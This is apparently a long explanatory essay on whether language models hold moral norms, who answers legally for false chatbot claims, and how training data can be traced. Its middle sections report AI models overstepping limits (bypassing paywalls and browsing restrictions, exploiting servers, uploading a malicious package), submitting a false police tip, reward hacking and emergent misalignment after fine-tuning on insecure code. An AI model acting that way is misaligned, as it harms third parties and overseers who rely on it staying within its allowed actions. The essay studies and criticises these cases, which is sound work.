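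Models also copy human inconsistencies. People are less willing to push a man in front of a runaway trolley than to divert it towards him, even when the same number of lives are at stake. According to *A moral Turing test* (2026), two early GPT-3.5 models showed the same framing effect. Agreement with human judgments is therefore a doubtful standard for a moral test, even before considering which humans to ask.

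### Testing for moral competence

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that matching human verdicts on carefully prepared cases is an inadequate test for a system that will advise people or act for them. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the non-experts on standard vignettes, but several did significantly worse on new scenarios that buried the morally important features among irrelevant details. Whoever writes a standard vignette has already done part of the moral reasoning by deciding which facts to mention. Tests of common sense showed a similar weakness.

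A group led by researchers at Google DeepMind addressed this problem in *Nature* in 2026. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* defines moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A chatbot could advise a hospital not to give a liver to a patient because the patient is unlikely to survive the operation, or because the patient's name resembles those of people its training text describes unfavourably. The performance is the same in both cases, but only the first reason is morally relevant. Changing the name and then the prognosis would show which one affects the advice, a test similar to removing the hidden fact in the car wash pairs.

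UAB, co-author Joshua May's university, quotes the argument that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". That seems right where there are too many possible situations to test. But the standard is hard to apply, because people disagree about which considerations are relevant, and a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 showed. The roadmap proposes a programme of tests and does not report that any model has passed. Until someone runs those tests, the best-supported answer to the charge of inconsistency is that models judge many ordinary cases well, but wording can still change their judgments in ways that no moral reason explains.

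### Bad code and broad misconduct

More surprisingly, training a model to write insecure code can change its moral conduct on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that had already been through post-training and trained them further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and gave no warning. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the further-trained GPT-4o gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means conduct that goes against what the developers or users intend.

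*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this effect did not appear in the controls, which were models trained on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational examples contained the same kind of flawed code but no deception. The model's conduct outside programming therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

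Anthropic found a related effect in a November 2025 study, described in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. A model trained on coding tasks from Claude's development learned to cheat on them. It also began to cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

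Researchers have looked inside models for what connects training on bad code with threats against humanity. In 2025, an OpenAI team reported using sparse autoencoders to find several features in GPT-4o that correspond to misaligned characters. One, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest control over the misaligned behaviour, and its activity helped predict which models would show it. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* reports that insecure code and harmful answers both affect a direction in the model's internal activity that governs aligned behaviour. It concludes that training on bad code erodes what post-training had built rather than creating a new, evil goal.

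These results support both the claim that a model represents norms and the claim that it holds them only shallowly. If a model had learned thousands of unrelated prohibitions, training it to break one should leave the others intact. The broad change suggests that something links deceiving a programmer to advocating tyranny, and the educational control suggests that the link has to do with wrongdoing. But the model does not hold a commitment very firmly if 6,000 examples of careless code can undo it and a few hundred harmless examples can restore it.

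Two objections limit this conclusion. First, the model might represent a type of character, such as the villain of many novels, instead of a norm. A novelist can write a convincing villain while disapproving of him or having no view of him. The name of OpenAI's feature fits this reading, although telling a villain from a careless teacher still takes some grasp of what people count as wrong. Second, the comparison with human firmness is unfair in one respect, because further training changes the weights directly, while a person who reads 6,000 bad programs can reflect on them and refuse to learn the lesson. A brain injury may be a better comparison, and when an injury destroys a person's values, nobody concludes that the person never had any.

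A model's conduct can also change while its weights, and whatever norms they contain, stay the same. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes an internal pattern that Anthropic's researchers labelled "desperation" in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern strengthened when the model was under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely.

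### What models did on real websites

Written tests leave out most of what makes acting well difficult. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got round restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

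Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on how Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form for information about unsolved murders. The model's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit forms in general. On 18 July it reached a page about a homicide and wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." It claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description, and left the contact fields empty. The police site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September.

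A decent person wouldn't need to be told not to invent a witness. Anthropic says Claude seems to have been producing sample content, not trying to mislead anyone. If that is correct, the failure is close to the car wash error, because the model treated a real form as an exercise and gave no weight to the detectives and relatives who might read the result. That would be more a failure to notice a moral fact than a decision to ignore it.

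The cases involving restrictions are harder to excuse this way. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which a model that can't finish a task works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Training on tasks that a program can grade rewards the model for finishing them. Unless the program also checks how the model finished, a model that stops at a paywall will score lower than one that bypasses it and completes the task.

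The October report shows what the models did but contains little about what they would have said about such conduct beforehand. An assessment that Anthropic published in September fills part of this gap. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices even though it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical.

The assessment mainly examined a more serious problem, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the exercise was misconfigured. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. Anthropic at first took this at face value and blamed the configuration. The researchers then re-ran the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited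 the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise the same outputs as real when shown them one at a time, without the task.

This looks like motivated reasoning, and it is direct evidence for the third charge, that models don't act on their judgements. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently in a similar exercise. It correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked much less often. Changing its behaviour in response to a morally relevant fact is roughly what the DeepMind group means by competence.

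How often this happens depends a lot on the setting. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe as the four Anthropic described. But in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). All these exercises called for a cyberattack and ran without the usual safeguards, so the rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

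People also fail to do what they say is right. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethics professors behave, on most measures, no better than other professors, and few would conclude that they have no ethics. So misconduct by itself can't show that a model has no norms. But we rarely rely on a person's stated values alone. We also know something about their past conduct and what they stand to lose, while a new model has little past conduct to judge and nothing to lose.

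### Whether a model can be held responsible

Philosophers usually hold an agent responsible only if it controls its actions and can recognise reasons against them. Opus 4.7's response to the clues about authorisation is a small piece of evidence that models can meet part of this requirement. Many philosophers add that the agent must be able to feel guilt, make amends or at least suffer some loss when blamed. Companies, for example, have no feelings, but people hold them responsible because they keep their identity over time and have money and a reputation to lose.

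A model has no lasting memories, property or experiences that matter to it, at least in the usual sense. The run of Haiku that wrote the tip ended long before anyone noticed, and later runs don't remember it. Developers can retrain the model, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. But retraining corrects a model without holding it accountable. For now, a chatbot loses nothing by apologising, though this could change if models come to have such memories, property or experiences. The Philadelphia police directed their complaint at "technology companies", which they said must keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

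## Who answers for what a model says

The Philadelphia police complained to companies because a court can fine a company or order it to stop. Whether anybody answers for a chatbot's claims depends on the organisations around the model. Editorial accountability has five parts, and a publisher can have some without the others:

- a named publisher, which puts out the claim under its own name
- sourcing standards, which set what evidence a claim needs
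- checking before publication
- visible corrections, which people who saw the error have a chance of seeing too
- liability, which lets a court make the publisher stop or pay

### One false claim in three places

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. According to the think tank AEI, ChatGPT warned him that it couldn't open his link. It then produced a summary anyway. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that the summary falsely claimed the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl found out within 90 minutes that the claim was wrong.

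Suppose a newspaper reporter had written the same sentence. An editor would normally ask to see the complaint before printing an accusation of embezzlement, and would notice the mistake at once. If the paper printed the accusation anyway, Walters could demand a correction and sue.

On Wikipedia, a volunteer could post the sentence immediately, because most articles need no prior approval. But the site's rules require a reliable published source for any damaging claim about a living person, and another volunteer could delete the sentence as soon as they saw it. The page history would show both changes. Walters could sue whoever wrote the sentence if he could identify them. Section 230, a 1996 American law, generally protects the foundation that runs the site by barring courts from treating a website as the publisher of what somebody else wrote.

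| | Newspaper | Wikipedia | ChatGPT in Riehl's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named publisher | The paper | A foundation runs the site, but volunteers write it, often under pseudonyms | OpenAI, which warned that answers could be wrong |
| Sourcing standard | The reporter needs the document | The writer needs a reliable published source | None that stopped a summary of an unread document |
| Check before publication | An editor | Usually none | None |
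| Visible correction | A printed notice | The page history | None |
| Liability | The paper | The volunteer, seldom the foundation | None, as a court later decided |

Newspapers and Wikipedia sometimes fall short of these standards, but each shows every reader the same text, so one well-informed reader can get an error fixed for everybody. ChatGPT gave its claim about Walters only to Riehl. He happened to check facts for a living, and he checked the claim, but nobody else could have spotted the error, and a correction would have had no other readers to reach.

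### Grokipedia

An encyclopedia written by a model removes that difference, because all its readers see the same page. Elon Musk's company xAI launched one, Grokipedia, on 27 October 2025, with articles that its Grok model had generated and "fact-checked". *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the whole encyclopedia, with the Wikipedia articles of the same title.

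They cut the articles into overlapping passages of 250 tokens and used another model to turn each passage into a list of numbers. For two such lists, a and b, the similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, as they do for identical passages. About 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they adapted Wikipedia, and these had an average similarity of 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77. Some of those without the notice were copies too. The entry on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's wording, including the faulty phrase "Commissioned on 1996".

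The sources differ more than the text does. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of 880 websites whose reliability they have often discussed, and Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to grade both encyclopedias:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
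| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Grokipedia cites the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia's matching articles cite neither. The figures for blacklisted sites somewhat exaggerate the gap, because Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite about twice as many sources, so each has more chances to include a bad one. Blacklisted sites' share of all citations is nearly four times as high on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, but is still only about one in a thousand.

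Musk's defence is that Wikipedia's standards are themselves the problem, and he has called the site an "extension of legacy media propaganda". If he is right, a list drawn up by Wikipedia's editors is a poor way to judge a rival that rejects their opinions. Some research gives the complaint a basis. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025) cites studies that found uneven coverage in Wikipedia, differences in how its articles portray men and women, and a political slant in its early articles that faded over time. Mainstream news outlets make up 40 of the 100 sites that Wikipedia cites most and 29 of Grokipedia's top 100. Academic sites make up two of Wikipedia's top 100 and 19 of Grokipedia's.

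However, Grokipedia also does worse on a separate set of ratings, which combines several expert groups' judgements of news sites. On these ratings, 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations are to higher-quality sites, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organisation behind Wikipedia, but he and Mantzarlis released their data for others to check.

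*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* compares 1,811 pairs of articles on heavily edited subjects and reports 21 references per 1,000 words on Grokipedia and 90 on Wikipedia. A few extreme pages may account for much of the Wikipedia average, because the figure varies widely between articles. Neither study checked whether the articles were true. Triedman and Mantzarlis preferred Grokipedia's version in at least one case, because it gave a readable summary of an actress's career where Wikipedia had one long list of films.

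Grokipedia's clearest weakness is how it handles corrections. At launch, readers could suggest a change but couldn't make one, and only the articles with the Wikipedia notice had a log of Grok's changes. A reader who thinks a Wikipedia article is slanted can look up who wrote the passage, read the argument about it and join in. Grokipedia offered fewer ways to trace and dispute a passage, although bias in Wikipedia is a reason to want more of them.

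### Assistants as a source of news

News is a harder test than an encyclopedia, because the facts are recent and assistants have to draw on other publishers' work. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to audit ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants common questions, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?", in 14 languages and collected about 3,000 answers. Journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025).

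Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. In the full report by the EBU and BBC, sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. Some of these answers credited a broadcaster with a false claim it had never made. EBU (2025) adds that 20% of all answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Including minor faults, 81% had some problem, according to the security association ASIS International.

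Gemini accounts for much of this, with significant problems in 76% of its answers and significant sourcing problems in 72%. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35% overall and 17% on sourcing. There were also signs of progress. In an earlier BBC study, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, compared with 37% in the new audit.

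The grading was blind, but the graders worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants had used, and they may have been strict about credit. An invented source, however, is an error by any standard. The graders didn't assess human summaries of the same news, so the audit can't show how much worse the assistants were than a hurried journalist. It also describes only the products of 2025.

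*Trust in news hits record low* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's international survey now get news from chatbots, up three percentage points from a year earlier. Among those under 35, the figure is 16%. Few of these chatbot users seem likely to catch a sourcing error, because only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

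### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In Germany, how much a company can rely on readers to check a model's output became a legal question. In January 2026, somebody searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The "AI Overview", a model-written summary that Google shows above many search results, began with "Yes". It said that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, kept changing its name and ignored letters. A second search six days later produced a further accusation, that the publisher sent bills for phone calls that had never taken place.

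The model had mixed up the publisher with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher. On 2 February the publisher's lawyers wrote to Google by letter and email. Google replied that it couldn't handle the complaint at that address, so the lawyers sent it again through an online form. A search on 10 February still gave much the same answer. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

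On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026, case 26 O 869/26) banned Google from repeating most of the claims about the publisher and a subsidiary, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

German law distinguishes between someone who causes such a harm directly and someone who contributes to another person's wrong. Courts had put search engines in the second group, as Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains, so a search engine had to act only when somebody pointed out an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should cover AI Overviews. The court disagreed for these reasons:

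- The overview answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and added advice on what to do. A list of links does none of this.
- It made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court gave this point the most weight.
- Google alone controls the model and its algorithms. It could also have compared the overview with the linked pages without contacting their authors, which it failed to do even after the complaint.
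- The owners of the linked pages hadn't made the false claims, so the publisher couldn't sue them. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, nobody would answer for the rest.

Earlier courts had also protected search engines because people need them to find things on the internet. The Munich court accepted this but pointed out that people can search perfectly well without AI Overviews.

At the hearing, Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that under press law, a newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headlines. The overview also made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google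 claimed for it.

The argument also has a practical problem, because users who follow an AI Overview's links often can't confirm even a true claim. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi in which AI Overviews answered 91% of questions correctly, but the linked pages didn't support 56% of those correct answers.

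Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026). It told The Decoder, in *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, that the case was about "specific and narrow errors". The ruling was a preliminary injunction, and other German courts need not follow it. Four days later a Berlin court ruled differently in a dispute over trademarks and unfair competition. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the judges held that users take AI summaries for digests of other people's websites, and that the operator only supplies the technical framework.

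The two courts decided different kinds of legal claim, so both rulings could stand, but they disagree about how an ordinary user reads an AI summary. On that point, the Munich court's argument seems stronger to me for the text it was judging. No user could have read the statement about changing names as a summary of the websites, because they didn't contain it.

Other German cases lean the same way as the Munich court. Vetrugno mentions a Hamburg ruling against a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm ruling on unfair competition that may go to the Federal Court of Justice. A Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for a false AI Overview. PPC Land (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case because the summary was not false.

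### Fault and disclaimers in American courts

Walters sued OpenAI in the state of Georgia and lost in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that the court gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

The first was about meaning. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader could take it as describing actual facts. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors, Riehl had received a message from ChatGPT that it couldn't open the document, and he knew from experience that its answers could be made up. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's conclusion that a reader like Riehl would not have believed the claim "without attempting to verify it".

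The second ground was fault. An ordinary plaintiff has to show at least negligence. A public figure, as the court considered Walters to be, must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters proved neither negligence nor actual malice. Actual malice is hard to prove when a program writes the sentence, because nobody at the company knows that the sentence exists. A plaintiff who has already complained is in a better position, since the company can no longer claim it didn't know. The remaining ground concerned damages.

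The disclaimers counted for so much partly because the court asked what a reader in Riehl's position would believe. Someone who had never seen a chatbot invent a lawsuit might believe more. If a general warning were always enough, a newspaper could escape liability by printing "some of this may be false" under its title. The Munich overview had no such warning in its text, and anyone who ran the search could have seen the overview, so the two cases differ in their facts as well as in the law. The plaintiffs also wanted different remedies. Walters wanted compensation, while the German publisher wanted Google to stop, which a German court can order without finding anybody at fault.

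The court did not rely on Section 230 when it ruled against Walters. Companies could try to use it as a defense, since a model's output derives from text that other people wrote. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it offers no protection here, because it covers only information that someone else provides, and the company's own system composed the false sentence. The Munich court made a similar point about claims found on none of the linked pages. In *Bouck*, a federal court let plaintiffs proceed on the related theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the court was only assuming the allegations to be true and that its decision binds no other court.

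A larger case is under way in Delaware, where Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google for $15 million in October 2025. Claims Journal (2026) lists the statements he attributes to Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, including false accusations of sexual assault, a link to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and arguments for executing him. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025) reports Google's reply that most of the complaints concern hallucinations the company dealt with in 2023.

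On 24 July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), calling the case "a new frontier for defamation law". The ruling only lets Starbuck try to prove his claims, and Volokh and Bambauer point out that Delaware makes it unusually easy to get that far. But the case has survived the stage at which a complete immunity would normally have ended it.

### Human review under the EU AI Act

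European law also rewards companies that put a person in charge of a text. Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies and public bodies to disclose when an AI system generated or manipulated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The labelling duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper doesn't have to label a machine-written election report if its editor checks the report and publishes it under the paper's name. A website that posts such reports unread must label them, even if it names a responsible editor. An encyclopedia article that only a model has checked wouldn't qualify for the exemption either. Under the Act's timetable as adopted in 2024, the duty has applied since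 2 August 2026.

The exemption requires three of the five parts of editorial accountability: a responsible publisher, a check and, through editorial control, some kind of standard. It doesn't require visible corrections or provide for compensation to anyone harmed by a false report. The Act also doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so an editor who skims a hundred reports an hour might claim the exemption. The exemption has little bearing on a chatbot's private answer to one user, which is hard to describe as published to inform the public.

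The Munich court found that the AI Act gave the publisher no claim against Google, only a way to complain to a regulator. The court relied instead on ordinary German law about reputation, which is much older than language models.

### Liability without understanding

The Munich court established what the overview meant, whether that was true and who controlled the system. It did not have to decide whether Google's model understood what a scam is. German courts determine what a statement means, including one by a human author, from how a reasonable and unprejudiced audience would take it, and they disregard what the speaker intended.

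Even if Bender is completely right that readers supply the meaning of a chatbot's output, Google can still be liable for what its users reasonably took the overview to mean. The legal test for meaning is how readers understand a text, so it is no defence that the overview means nothing in itself and therefore accuses no one.

Companies also often answer for things that have no understanding. A car maker, for example, is liable for brakes that fail. In Vetrugno's view, a company's board can be accountable for a system without understanding each of its outputs, as long as it controls the system. When American law requires actual malice, which is a state of mind, the state of mind that matters is that of the people who run the company.

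The ruling is also a problem for the proposal by Bender and her colleagues to treat accountability for a text's truth as a test of communicative intent. A court order made Google accountable for these overviews without changing the model. By that test, the same sentence from the same model would be closer to real communication in Munich than in Georgia. They could reply that they mean more than liability, such as a readiness to stand behind a claim and give reasons for it, and Google didn't stand behind this one. That reply is fair, but they would then have to accept that a company can be liable for a claim that nobody means.

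Understanding wouldn't produce accountability either. If a model understood embezzlement perfectly and its owner successfully disclaimed every word, Walters would be no better off.

However, liability can replace only some of what an editor does. Defamation law protects people and companies that a false claim identifies and harms. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle or misquotes a minister to the minister's advantage, usually nobody can sue. Many of the faults in the EBU audit were of this kind. Readers depend on sourcing standards, checks and corrections to deal with them, and no court in these cases ordered those measures.

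### Cost, scale and free speech

Companies object that they can't check everything. The Decoder estimates that even at 91% accuracy, Google's overviews contain millions of wrong answers every hour, far more than any staff of editors could read. If each error could lead to a lawsuit, smaller companies with no legal department might be the first to give up.

The Munich court didn't require anyone to read every answer. Because the publisher had complained twice, the court left open whether a company may wait for a complaint before checking. It also noted that Google had offered no evidence for its claim that liability would make AI search impossible. Google did make a correction in this case, and later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context. This shows that a correction can be precise, but not what it would cost to make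 thousands of them a day.

Waiting for complaints puts part of the burden on the victims, who have to discover what strangers are reading about them in a chatbot's answers. Because answers vary from one user to the next, the victims may never see the worst ones. Three weeks after the publisher's lawyers first wrote, Google was still asking for information. A company that profits from giving answers on this scale can better afford a working complaints desk than the people it names.

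The free speech objection is harder to answer. The court gave little weight to Google's interest in expressing opinions, because an overview is "the result of an algorithm" and not anybody's conviction. That may be right about Google, but readers also have an interest in frank warnings. Some companies do trap their customers, and an overview that includes this fact is useful. Grünecker, a law firm, fears that liability for every generated answer will encourage "overly restrictive content moderation", in which models produce nothing negative about anyone.

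The details of the ruling give this fear some support. Because the factual claims were so damaging, Google had to show that they were true, and the customer reviews it submitted weren't enough. Some of those reviewers did complain of paid subscriptions that never arrived and of unjustified demands for money. A cautious company might therefore leave out real complaints as well as invented ones. A narrower duty would be to compare a disputed answer with its sources and remove whatever they don't support. Under that duty, Google would have had to delete the invented connection to other companies, but it could still have reported the customers' complaints if the overview presented them as allegations.

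## What publishing the training data would show

Google could have checked the Munich overview against the pages it linked to. When a chatbot answers from its weights alone, it has no linked pages, and the nearest thing to a source is its training data. Critics of opaque models therefore often ask companies to publish that data. How much this would help depends on what a company publishes and what the reader wants to know.

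### Four degrees of disclosure

Suppose a chatbot says, without searching the web, that the mayor of a small town took a bribe in 2014. The mayor denies it, and a journalist wants to know where the claim came from. The more the developer has published, the more she can find out:

| The developer publishes | What the journalist can find out about the claim |
|---|---|
| A summary of sources | Whether the developer collected the kind of text that might contain it, such as local news or forum posts |
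| Documentation of each dataset | What the developer filtered out and why, and so whether a report clearing the mayor might have been lost |
| A searchable corpus | Whether the claim occurs in the training text, how often, and who published it |
| All the data, with the training code and the weights | Whether the model would still have made the claim if a particular document had been missing |

A searchable corpus is the first of these that deals with the claim itself. A search that found nothing would suggest that the model had made up the bribe or confused the mayor with somebody else. Searching the corpus would also show whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data.

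Outsiders can investigate the causes of a model's outputs only if its developer releases everything, including the training data. Full release is rare, and many companies that let anyone download a model's weights keep the training text private. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, which publishes the training data for its OLMo models.

### Matching an answer to the corpus

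The institute also runs a search tool for those data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain how it compares an answer with everything the model trained on, which for the largest OLMo-2 model is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that also occurs word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence, start or stop in the middle of a word, or be part of a longer match.
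2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens in the training data, so that long stretches with rare words get the lowest scores. For an answer of 450 tokens it keeps the 23 lowest.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and passages that come from the same document.
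5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the answer, and highlights the best matches most brightly.

Reading 4.6 trillion tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the developers list every position in the corpus in advance, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match for a piece of the answer, the program looks up where that piece would fall in the list. It can do this in about 42 steps by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. The longest match must be at one of the two entries next to that place. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took 4.5 seconds per answer on average.

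In one example from Liu and colleagues, OLMo's output includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool finds that wording in the training data and, for most web pages, gives the address of the original, so a user can judge how reliable the source is. In another example, the model solves a maths competition problem, and one line of its calculation, showing that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in the post-training data.

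A match can mislead if it comes from a page that quotes a claim to deny it. The pieces of a sentence may also match separately. Barez and colleagues give a biography of Celine Dion in which "Her career took off when she won the 1988" is one match and the name of the contest begins another. If a model combined half a sentence about one singer with half a sentence about another, both halves could match and the sentence could still be false.

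Exact matching also misses anything reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match, and the tool fell 30 to 45 points behind a rival method on a score for how high each ranked the true source. A journalist who found no match for the bribe would need to try other wordings before concluding that the model invented the bribe.

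Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. If a thousand pages give the date of the World's Fair, removing any one of them would probably not change the answer.

### Estimating what a document changed

The direct way to find out whether a document caused an answer is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and ask the same question. Doing this for each of billions of documents would take too much computation. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

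Imagine training a model with one document, x, counting for more or less than usual. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

(average loss on the other documents) + ε · L(x, θ)

where L(x, θ) is the model's loss on x, and ε sets how much x counts. The influence of x on an answer is the rate at which the answer's log-probability, f, changes as ε changes:

influence(x) = −∇f(θ\*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x, θ\*)

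Here θ\* stands for the trained weights. The formula has three parts:

- ∇L(x, θ\*) lists how the loss on the document would change if each weight rose slightly.
- H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one document into the shift in the weights that would result once they had all readjusted.
- ∇f(θ\*) lists how the answer's log-probability would change if each weight rose slightly.

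A made-up model with a single weight shows how they combine. Suppose raising the weight lowers the document's loss at a rate of 3, the curvature is 2, and raising the weight increases the answer's log-probability at a rate of 0.4. The influence is then −0.4 × ½ × (−3) = 0.6. The positive result means that the document makes the answer more likely, while a negative one would mean that it makes the answer less likely.

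For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, far too many to compute. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) approximated H from 100,000 documents using a method called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent of one another. They also left out the weights that move information between tokens and ignored any effect of fine-tuning, although the answers they studied came from fine-tuned models. The formula is also an approximation, because it predicts the effect of a large change, such as removing a document, from the effect of a tiny one.

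Ranking all the pretraining data for one question still takes about as much computation as pretraining the model did, because the program has to compute ∇L for every document. Ruis and colleagues therefore used a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens, and processed their questions together. They could handle only about 80 at once, because for each question the program has to hold a list with as many entries as the model has weights.

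They checked the method by removing documents it scored as influential from a model's fine-tuning data and training the model again. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This is good evidence that the scores reflect causal influence to some extent, though the test used much less data than a whole pretraining corpus.

### Facts have sources, procedures have many

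Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple math questions on two-step sums, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations.

The factual answers often depended on documents that stated them. At least one of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one. Ruis and colleagues attribute the lower figure to more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. The influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next. Some were in Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for the English wording would have missed them.

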